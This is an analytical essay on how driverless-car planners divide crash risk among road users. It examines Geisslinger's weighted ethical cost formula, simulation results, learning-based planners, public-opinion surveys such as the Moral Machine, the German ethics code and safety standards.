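The maximum acceptable risk is a ceiling that applies before the planner compares costs. If any path stays below it, the planner must choose among those paths. Geisslinger shows the effect with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a ceiling, the car overtakes, because the cost function penalizes lost speed as well as risk. The further the car falls below its target speed, the more risk it will accept to get past. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about overtaking. The planner has to look far enough ahead for this to work. With a horizon of one second instead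 of two, the car can pull out before the planner's calculation includes the danger.

This ceiling resembles the hard constraint in the delivery robot example, but a car may have no path below it, for instance when somebody runs into the road. The planner then compares all the paths again by risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort. That seems right, because a rigid prohibition would leave the car with no permitted path. But it means that the ceiling gives the least protection to people who are already in the most danger.

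Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what the ceiling should be. They compare it to a speed limit, which also trades some people's safety for everyone's convenience, though few people think of it as a trade-off.

### Four terms in one formula

Most of the moral content is in the part of the cost function that deals with risk. Suppose *n* people are involved and person *i* faces the risk *R*ᵢ. The formula combines four quantities:

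- **average risk:** the sum of all the *R*ᵢ divided by *n*. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle, and it is the utilitarian part of the formula.
- **average difference in risk:** the gap between two people's risks, averaged over every possible pair. This is the equality principle.
- **greatest possible harm:** the highest *H* that anyone could suffer on the path, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1. They call this the maximin principle and trace it to John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off.
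- **responsibility:** the sum of *r*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ runs from 0 for somebody with no responsibility for the danger up to, but never reaching, 1.

The planner adds the first three, each multiplied by a weight, and subtracts the fourth:

cost of risk = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − (*w*₁/*n*) × responsibility

The subtraction discounts a person's risk, so if a cyclist has an *r* of 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the average as anyone else's.

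The 2022 preprint misprints this formula. It repeats the average-risk term where the text describes the responsibility term, so the two cancel out and average risk disappears from the calculation. Restoring the responsibility term is not enough, because the preprint doesn't divide it by the number of people, *n*. With three people, the risk to a cyclist with an *r* of 0.5 would then add a third of its value to the cost and subtract half, so the car could lower the cost by endangering the cyclist more. Geisslinger's dissertation includes the division by *n* and explains that it prevents the car from deliberately trying to increase the risk to people deemed responsible.

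Responsibility has three sources in this system. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each person could reach both physically and legally, and that person is responsible if a collision would happen outside it. The second is room for manoeuvre, so a driver who runs into the car ahead is responsible for the crash. The third is vehicle weight, which gives drivers a small amount of responsibility at all times. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will discourage pedestrians who know that driverless cars will stop from stepping out in front of them.

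The values of *r* remain open, and it isn't clear that a car could ever assign them well. The researchers point out that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker. The car may also detect a driver swerving and treat that driver as responsible, when the driver was avoiding a third vehicle beyond the range of the car's sensors. In both cases the discount would give less protection to somebody who had done nothing wrong.

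### A worked example

The weights matter a good deal even in a simple case. Suppose a driverless car is overtaking a cyclist while another driver approaches in the opposite lane. The car can pass close to the cyclist (path A) or move out towards the oncoming car (path B). The risks below are invented, and much larger than those in normal traffic.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
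| Risk to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Risk to the other driver | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average risk | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Average difference between pairs | 0.027 | 0.007 |

For path A, the three differences are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which average about 0.027. For path B they are 0.01, 0 and 0.01.

A planner that minimizes only average risk takes path A, which passes close to the cyclist. If average risk and average difference have equal weight, the totals are 0.050 for A and 0.033 for B, so the car takes path B and leaves the cyclist more room. The planner chooses B whenever the weight on differences is more than a sixth of the weight on the average. Geisslinger used a small online survey to derive weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for differences and 0.35 for the greatest harm. Using only the first two weights, B has a slightly lower total than A, 0.0149 compared with 0.0156.

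The margin is so small that any *r* above about 0.12 for the cyclist reverses the choice. If the cyclist has broken a rule and gets an *r* of 0.5, for example, the cost of path A falls to 0.011 and that of path B to 0.013, so the car passes close.

The third term can also reverse the choice of path. Suppose the worst possible injury on path A is the cyclist's, at 0.5, and the worst on path B is the passenger's in a head-on crash, at 0.6. With the survey's weight of 0.35 and γ set to 10, this term adds about 0.0018 more to path B than to path A, and the car takes path A. With γ at 15, the difference falls below 0.0002, and the car takes path B. Geisslinger introduces γ as a technical adjustment that keeps the term in the same range as the others, but setting it is also a moral choice, because in this example it determines how close the car comes to the cyclist.

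More troubling, the equality term can make the planner raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Consider a path C that is the same as B except that the cyclist's risk is 0.03 instead of 0.02. Everyone's risk is now equal, so the average difference is zero. With equal weights, the total is 0.030 for C and 0.033 for B, so the planner picks C. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

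Geisslinger gives an extreme example of levelling down, in which the equality principle alone would choose certain, maximal injury to two people over a slight risk to one of them. He concludes that no principle should be used alone. But combining principles helps only if the weights are right. If the greatest harm is the same on both paths, the planner can level down whenever the weight on differences is more than half the weight on the average. The survey weights are below that limit, but the equal weights in Geisslinger and colleagues' preprint are above it. Responsibility also lowers the limit, so with the survey weights and an *r* above about 0.55 for the cyclist, path C beats path B again. The corrected formula therefore stops the average-risk term from rewarding harm to a responsible person, but the equality term can still do so.

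### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner on 2,000 simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which has no term for risk. In the preprint, they looked at the 100 highest risks each planner produced. The ethical planner put its own car at similar risk to the selfish planner, but the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower.

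The dissertation repeats the comparison with the survey weights and reports the harm in the simulated crashes. It also tests three of the principles on their own. The figures are totals over all 2,000 scenes, and 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user.

| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
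| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (combined) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The biggest improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half as much harm as the standard one. Other road users benefited more than the car's own passengers did, because a car that avoids crashes to protect its passengers also avoids hitting other people.

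Switching the planner from selfish to ethical hardly changes the total harm, but it changes who gets hurt. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists falls by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the driverless car, and harm to the car does rise by 0.51. But harm to the remaining road users, who are mostly in other vehicles, rises by about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23 (each figure is the difference between the third and fourth columns). This larger increase may well be fair, since people in other vehicles also have a metal shell around them, but the planner's designers emphasise the shift to the driverless car.

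The results also raise doubts about combining principles. The planner that minimised only average risk did less harm than the combined planner in total, to its own car, and to other road users as a whole. It did more harm only to pedestrians and cyclists, by 0.08. The planner that used only the greatest-harm principle, which is meant to protect the worst-off, did more than three times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the combined planner. The principle ignores probability, so a car following it can steer away from a very unlikely disaster and into a likely injury that is only slightly less severe. Yet it has about a third of the total weight in the combined formula. Crashes were few, so differences of a few tenths could be due to chance, but these results don't show that the extra terms are worth their complexity. A defender could answer that those terms are meant to ensure fairness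 to individuals, which totals don't measure.

Adding a ceiling on risk helped more than changing the weights did. With a ceiling of one in 100,000, the combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter ceiling of one in a million, it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this rise to the simulation, in which the other vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react to the driverless car. If the car slows down for safety, another vehicle may hit it from behind.

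The other road users in these scenes cannot react, which affects all of the results. Real drivers brake and swerve, and they may behave differently around a driverless car that gives cyclists more room. The responsibility term, the part of the formula most likely to cause offence, has no evidence behind it because it could not be tested. If nobody else can react, avoiding every collision is up to the driverless car, and there is no responsibility to share out. The scenes are also not typical traffic. Some come from real recordings, but their makers designed others to be nearly unsolvable, and in a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenes the winning planners solved only 36 to 50 per cent.

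When the paper came out, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said that it would test the software on the road with a research vehicle named EDGAR. The software's speed could be an obstacle. In the prototype, calculating risk and responsibility more than doubled the planning time for each path. The moral formula accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the extra time. Estimating the probability and severity of collisions takes much longer.

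### Whether the principles belong together

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose one another in certain situations.

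Geisslinger's dissertation contains an answer to the second charge, though perhaps not an intended one. He agrees that the principles conflict and constructs cases to show it. In one, the choice is between a 50 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm to one person and a 50 per cent chance of moderate harm to each of two people. Average risk favours the first option, while equality and greatest harm favour the second. Geisslinger sees such conflicts as the reason to use several principles, because each corrects for the others' flaws.

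This answer is partly reasonable. W. D. Ross's duties also conflict, and few people think that makes them useless. But Ross held that people must judge which duty is stronger in each case, whereas a weighted sum fixes the principles' relative weights in advance for every case. Anderson and colleagues' doubt about weighted sums applies here too. A single weight for equality cannot reflect that equality might matter a great deal between two cyclists and hardly at all when one of the two people is speeding.

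The greatest-harm term looks like the clearest case of a principle taken out of context. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, where it concerns how well the worst-off group can expect to live. The planner applies the idea to a two-second manoeuvre and replaces the worst-off person with the worst conceivable injury. In the worked example, the cyclist on path A faces by far the most risk, but the greatest-harm term still counts in favour of path A because the passenger on path B could suffer the most severe injury, however improbable. A term that gave priority to whoever faced the highest *risk* would be closer to what Rawls had in mind, and it would have favoured path B.

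Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on self-driving cars and moral dilemmas. Hölzer (2025) reviews the book in the article *Enter Technico* and takes its message to be that the public has to decide whom the cars save.

### Risk from the other person's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that existing planners calculate every risk from the driverless car's point of view, although the danger may look different to other road users. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then pulls in front. The car's sensors have tracked the other vehicle throughout, so the car can predict its movements well and rates the manoeuvre as safe. But the other driver has only just seen the car and has little idea what it will do next.

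They say that the Munich planner ignores such asymmetries, both in what people know and in how badly a crash would hurt them. The first criticism is fair, because the planner has no term for how predictable the car is to others. The second is too strong, since the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car different values in the same collision, as the example with the 90 kg cyclist shows.

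Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates how uncertain each other road user is about the car's next movements, and calculates a second risk from that uncertainty. It can minimise one of three cost functions: an egoistic one that counts only the risks from the car's perspective, an altruistic one that counts only those from other people's perspectives, and a collective one that averages the two. They ran it on 683 CommonRoad scenes of junctions, merging and motorway driving, with the other road users' uncertainty set to low, moderate or high.

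Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. On this evidence, a planner that ignores its own passengers is not a moral improvement.

The driving also changed in a seemingly sensible way. At one merging point, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them when they couldn't. So considering other people's view of the car doesn't always make it drive more cautiously.

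These percentages are risks calculated by the planner, not counts of injuries, and they come from simulated scenes in which the other traffic doesn't react. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models that could estimate it are at an early stage. The argument depends on whether that uncertainty leads drivers to act dangerously or only alarms them, which the simulation can't show because nobody in it can be startled. If a startled driver brakes or swerves, the surprise creates real danger, and the car ought to count it. If the driver is merely alarmed, the harm is of another kind, and it isn't obvious how much extra physical risk a passenger should bear to spare somebody a fright.

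### Learning to keep risk within a limit

The planners described so far score each path while the car is driving. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) instead train the car beforehand, by reinforcement learning. Their system, EthicAR, is rewarded for ordinary driving goals such as making good progress, and receives a separate penalty for ethical risk. Like the Munich planner's measure of risk, this penalty combines the probability of a collision with its severity for everyone involved.

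Keeping reward and ethical risk separate lets the designer state the goal as "maximise the expected reward, provided that the expected total of ethical risk stays below η", where η is a limit the designer chooses. During training, the system multiplies the ethical risk by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the risk is above the limit and falls once it is below. This partly solves the problem with fixed weights that the robot on the bridge illustrated, because the designer sets the limit and training finds the weight needed to keep to it.

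But the limit applies to an expected total, in which future risks count for less than immediate ones. A policy can therefore satisfy it and still include an occasional dangerous manoeuvre, if the rest of its driving is safe enough. The Munich planner's ceiling applies to each path separately, so it protects the person beside the car more reliably, at least when some path below the ceiling exists.

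Serious dangers are rare in recorded traffic, so a system that learned equally from every moment would learn little about them. Li and Okhrin therefore have EthicAR store its experiences and return to the high-risk ones more often. It learns to set a target for the car's speed and position in the lane. Conventional software then turns the target into a smooth path and controls the steering and speed.

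Li and Okhrin report that in tests with real traffic data, which included pedestrians and cyclists, EthicAR produced less ethical risk than other methods and drove no worse. They present learning partly as a way to avoid the careful tuning that planners with explicit formulas need, though somebody still has to choose η and define the cost. As with Delphi, learning also makes the result harder to dispute. A critic of the Munich planner can trace path C to the equality term, but the same flaw in EthicAR would show only in how the car drives.

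The tests also gave EthicAR an advantage it would not have on the road. It predicts vehicles' movements with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists it uses the paths they actually took in the recordings, with some random error added. A real car would have to predict the path of a pedestrian, who can stop or turn round in a single step.

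## Who decides what a driverless car should protect

Someone has to choose the weights and limits that a planner uses to divide risk. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) names three groups who could make such decisions: the people who buy the cars, the companies that program them, and the governments that regulate them. Any of these groups could look for guidance in public opinion, an official code of ethics or a safety standard. These sources conflict in places, and none covers everything a planner has to decide.

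### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of US residents in 2015 and published the results in *Science* the following year. In a typical scenario, a car can either kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In the first survey, 76 per cent of the 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and the preference for sacrifice became strong when five or more lives were at stake. Someone who only counted lives would swerve to save two pedestrians, so many participants seem to have given the passenger some extra weight.

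Their answers changed when they were asked about buying a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, such as a relative, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protects its passengers, but only 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but 33 as a choice for the participants' own. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because participants wanted casualty-minimising cars on the road but each had a reason to ride in another kind.

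Governments often solve such dilemmas by law, for example by requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. But participants' average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten people. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring sacrifice could lead to more deaths overall by delaying a safer technology.

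A hypothetical example shows why the delay matters so much. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a month in some country, driverless cars would kill 500, and a law requiring the cars to sacrifice a passenger to save several others would prevent 5 more deaths a month. Each month of delay then causes 500 more deaths, and the law would take 100 months, or more than eight years, to save that many people. Such dilemmas are probably rare, so even a small effect on adoption could outweigh the benefit of resolving them well.

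The size of that effect is uncertain, because the surveys measured intentions about a product that nobody could buy. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that these attitudes may not last, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the casualty-minimising model, and that most cars carry only one person. That weakens the dilemma somewhat, though these participants still opposed the law. The surveys also assumed that the buyer chooses the algorithm, whereas in a driverless taxi the operating company does.

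People act much as their moral judgements suggest when the danger is only virtual. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found that participants driving a virtual car generally spared as many people as possible. One condition involved self-sacrifice, but nobody in a simulator risks anything, so the result is closer to what people approve of in surveys than to what they buy.

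### Forty million verdicts

The largest attempt to measure public opinion on the subject is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario shows a car that will kill one of two groups, depending on whether it stays on course or swerves, and the user chooses the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 scenarios. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes babies, executives, homeless people, dogs and cats.

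The scenarios vary nine things at once: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. This lets the researchers separate the effects. For each factor, they calculate the difference between the probability that users spare characters with one attribute and the probability that they spare characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else. For age, the difference is 0.49 in favor of the young. When the choice is between a younger and an older group, the two probabilities add up to 1, so users spared the younger group about three times in four.

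The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Users' age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their answers and never reversed a preference.

Where people lived made more difference. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a strong preference for sparing women. A manufacturer that followed these averages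 would have to program its cars to give an old person's life a different weight in Japan than in France.

Some of the differences between countries are a poor basis for policy. Users in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters. A car that weighted lives by those preferences would extend the inequality to who survives a crash. This illustrates Talat and colleagues' objection to Delphi that a majority's verdict can reflect its prejudices.

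The sample is also limited because users chose to take part. Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. They argue that the clusters match known cultural groupings, which is some evidence that the answers are not noise, but they also tell policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. The website also showed users exactly who everyone was and who would die, information a real car never has with certainty.

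### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to making users choose which of two groups a car should kill, because a user who thinks the car should ignore gender cannot say so. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain directly how cars should be programmed, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When the third option was available, 97.9 per cent took it. About 80 per cent also chose equal treatment for children and the elderly. Most people still wanted the car to save the larger number of people.

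Bigman and Gray also argue that if the website had made users choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answer that the wording favoured equality because only the first two options mentioned killing. An equally accurate third option, they argue, would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection with a second study, in which the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). But as Awad and colleagues point out, support for equality fell by 16 to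 27 percentage points on half the questions. On lawfulness, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each factor after making their 13 decisions. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Users mostly chose the midpoint for gender, fitness and status, although their decisions had favoured high-status characters. On the age slider, most still favoured the young. The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on those decisions. If a user had always spared children, the age slider started on the children's side.

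The studies consistently support saving more lives and ignoring gender, fitness and status. Their findings on age depend on how the researcher asks the question. Age also had the largest effect of any personal feature in the original experiment, so a government that wants to follow public opinion on age first has to decide which question measures that opinion.

### Learning priorities from two people

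An engineer can train the car's software directly on human verdicts instead of averaging survey answers into a policy. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues did this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), using 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a collision. The software receives 40 numbers describing the scene, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

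Human raters looked at pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. From these choices a reward model learned to give each manoeuvre a score, on the assumption that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The driving software then practised by reinforcement learning. Its reward was 70 per cent the learned score and 30 per cent a fixed reward for safety. Mbrice and colleagues finally compared its choices with a utilitarian rule that picks whichever manoeuvre harms the fewest pedestrians.

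The software agreed with the rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Always swerving left would have scored about 50 per cent over the whole set of 200 scenarios, because it was the correct answer in half of them. When the researchers trained the software on the fixed reward alone, without human feedback, agreement peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the software learned ethics from how people practise it rather than from how philosophers define it, and that the raters had rewarded heroic self-sacrifice over saving the most people.

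That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that there were only two raters, so the results describe two people's preferences at most, and they may not even do that. The trained software never swerved left in any scenario, though it did swerve right, and a preference for heroism wouldn't explain the difference. A fault in training would explain it better, and the researchers themselves say, in describing the training curves, that the reward model had overfitted to noise. The two percentages also aren't comparable. No number of correct answers out of 40 comes to 90.3 per cent, so the higher figure must come from something other than the 40 test scenarios.

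The experiment illustrates how much depends on whom the developers ask. Delphi was at least trained on the judgments of many people, although the group was skewed towards educated white Americans. A car trained like this one would apply two people's reactions to everybody on the road.

Developers can also take priorities from a tradition. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics. They reduced these by hand to ten principles, such as benevolence and propriety, and wrote up 135 driving cases that apply them. A language model consults the three most similar cases before each decision. In a motorway simulation, the model finished 72 to 93 per cent of runs without a collision, depending on the traffic, and beat the other language-model drivers they tested.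 This result concerns safety and can't show that the principles are right. The principles also depend on the researchers' judgement, since they selected the tradition, screened the keywords and approved the cases.

### Two official codes

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop to write ethical rules for automated driving. A former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 states that nobody can program a genuine choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 covers accidents that the car can no longer avoid, and it has four parts:

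- the car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution;
- it must not offset victims against one another;
- general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable;
- people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile. A car that swerves towards one person to avoid five seems to offset the one against the five, but it also reduces the number of injuries. The rule could mean that a manufacturer may adopt a general policy that lowers everyone's risk in advance, but that the car may not choose a particular person to harm in order to save others. Awad and colleagues read the rule as leaving the question open.

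| | Moral Machine | Surveys that offered equal treatment | German rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over animals | Strong preference | Not asked | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Strong preference | Most still save more | Reducing injuries may be justifiable; offsetting victims is forbidden |
| Young over old | Strong preference | About 80% choose equality | Forbidden |
| Women over men | Weak preference | Over 90% choose equality | Forbidden |
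| Passengers first | Slight preference for pedestrians | Most choose equality | Forbidden if it sacrifices people who are not involved |

The clearest conflict is over age. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child to save adults, though they do not claim that governments must follow public opinion on this. Bigman and Gray's results suggest the backlash might be weaker, although people's answers to a general policy question may be a poor guide to how they would react to the death of a particular child.

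The code also conflicts with what Bonnefon and colleagues' participants wanted to buy. Suppose a car can save its passenger only by swerving onto the pavement and hitting a pedestrian. The last part of Rule 9 forbids the swerve, because the passenger took part in creating the risk and the pedestrian did not. A car that always puts its passengers first would swerve. The rule is less clear about a person crossing the road, who may or may not count as involved.

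Rule 9 applies only when an accident is unavoidable. In ordinary driving, Rule 5 requires cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so a car may slow down because it detects children near a school. Once a crash is certain, the car must stop treating children differently. A lawyer can draw that distinction, but the Munich planner can't, because it uses the same formula in an emergency and the probability of a collision rises gradually. Leaving age out of the formula avoids the problem but loses some accuracy, since an eighty-year-old is more likely than a twenty-year-old to be seriously injured in the same collision.

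The European Commission set up its own group of 14 experts, which published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* in 2020. The report endorses the German ban on using age and gender, but it focuses less on whom a car should hit than on what its makers owe other people. It argues that dilemmas are neither the only ethical issue in vehicle safety nor the most urgent. *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues*, by group member Mladenović (2021), lists the first recommendations: reduce physical harm, design cars so that people cannot easily misuse them, set standards for testing on open roads, and consider revising traffic rules. Several later recommendations concern who must explain a crash, who is to blame and who compensates the victims.

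### The dispute over trolley cases

Many people who write about driverless cars share the expert group's impatience with dilemmas. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases fit real driving badly, because outcomes are uncertain and the car manages risk continuously instead of choosing suddenly between two results.

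Uncertainty can change what a car should do even when the principle stays the same. Suppose two pedestrians are ahead and a wall is to the side. In the trolley version, staying on course kills both pedestrians and swerving kills the one passenger, so a car that minimises deaths swerves. Now suppose the car can brake hard while staying on course, so that each pedestrian has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and that hitting the wall has a 30 per cent chance of killing the passenger. Staying on course then leads to 0.2 expected deaths and swerving to 0.3, so a car following the same principle stays on course. An engineer who used a survey answer about the first version as a general instruction to swerve would increase expected deaths in the second.

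Trolley cases also leave out who is responsible for the outcome. Under Rule 8 of the German code, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. Courts can make that allowance afterwards because the driver had no time to think. A manufacturer has years to make the same decision, so its engineers can't plead panic if they write it into software. According to Rule 10, responsibility shifts from drivers to the companies and public bodies behind the system.

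Defenders reply that dilemmas matter even if they are rare. Awad and colleagues argue that people need to agree beforehand how to resolve them. Bonnefon and colleagues argue, more practically, that even a very rare case will attract enough publicity to affect whether people accept the technology. The cases are deliberately artificial. If two scenarios differ only in the number of victims, any change in people's answers must be due to that number. Realistic crashes differ in many details at once, so researchers couldn't tell which one changed the answers.

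This defence works for principles but not for the weights a planner needs, such as how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable for a given reduction in risk to a cyclist. Answers about certain death cannot supply those weights, since people may reasonably feel differently about a certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of one. Bonnefon and colleagues' second survey comes closest, because it shows roughly how many pedestrians must be saved before people would give up a passenger. They say the discussion has to move on to risk, and suggest asking whether a car may avoid a motorcyclist by steering into a wall, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Surveys that ask questions like this would be more useful to an engineer than more trolley cases.

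### How safe is safe enough

Most regulation sets how safe a car must be to be allowed on the road and avoids choosing between victims. Rule 2 of the German code requires a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human drivers cause. The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without the cars.

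The choice of comparison matters because the average crash rate includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Suppose those drivers cover 10 per cent of all miles and cause 40 per cent of crashes. Careful drivers then cause 60 per cent of crashes over 90 per cent of the miles, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. A driverless car with a crash rate at 80 per cent of the average would pass the German test and would reduce total harm if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would be more dangerous than a careful driver. Whether to allow such a car is a dilemma that affects far more people than any trolley case. Banning it would keep a car that could save lives off the road, but allowing it would expose some people who drive carefully, or ride with someone who does, to more danger than before.

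Proving that a car meets either standard takes a great deal of driving because deaths are rare. Chen and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that put the distance needed at up to hundreds of billions of miles. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet covers *m* million miles without a death is e^(−*m*/100). This falls to 5 per cent at about 300 million miles, so even a fleet that caused no deaths would have to drive that far before its makers could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer than human drivers. A fleet only 20 per cent safer would need more than 5 billion miles.

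Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner. In 2025 a team at Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* between its cars and human benchmarks from the same cities and similar roads. It covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent.

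An effect that large is hard to dismiss, even though the company's own researchers did the study and the company supplied the mileage. The study provides little evidence about deaths, because at the human rate assumed above, ordinary drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and it covers only one company in a few cities. American companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal safety regulator, so outsiders can check the crash count, but to check the crash rate they also need the distance driven and a fair human comparison.

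*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* warns that simple comparisons of injuries per million kilometres can mislead. For example, if cheap driverless taxis halved the injury rate but people travelled twice as far, just as many people would be hurt. A pedestrian who never used the taxis would meet twice as many cars, each half as dangerous, and would be no safer.

### Who bears the risk that remains

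A lower total does not determine who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 serious injuries a year, 60 to people in vehicles and 40 to people on foot or on bicycles. Three driverless fleets could each cut the total to 50:

| | People in vehicles | People on foot or on bicycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Fleet B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
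| Fleet C | 35 | 15 | 50 |

All three fleets have a positive balance of risks. But fleet A makes the streets more dangerous than before for people outside vehicles, and the total doesn't show this because the passengers' gains outweigh it. The European expert group's recommendation would rule out fleet A, since the group wants safety to improve for all road users, including children, cyclists and the elderly. In the terms used for planners, this adds a constraint for each group of road users to the limit on the total. Regulators could enforce it fairly easily by requiring separate crash figures for each group. On the evidence up to January 2025, Waymo's cars would probably pass, because injury crashes fell for pedestrians and cyclists too.

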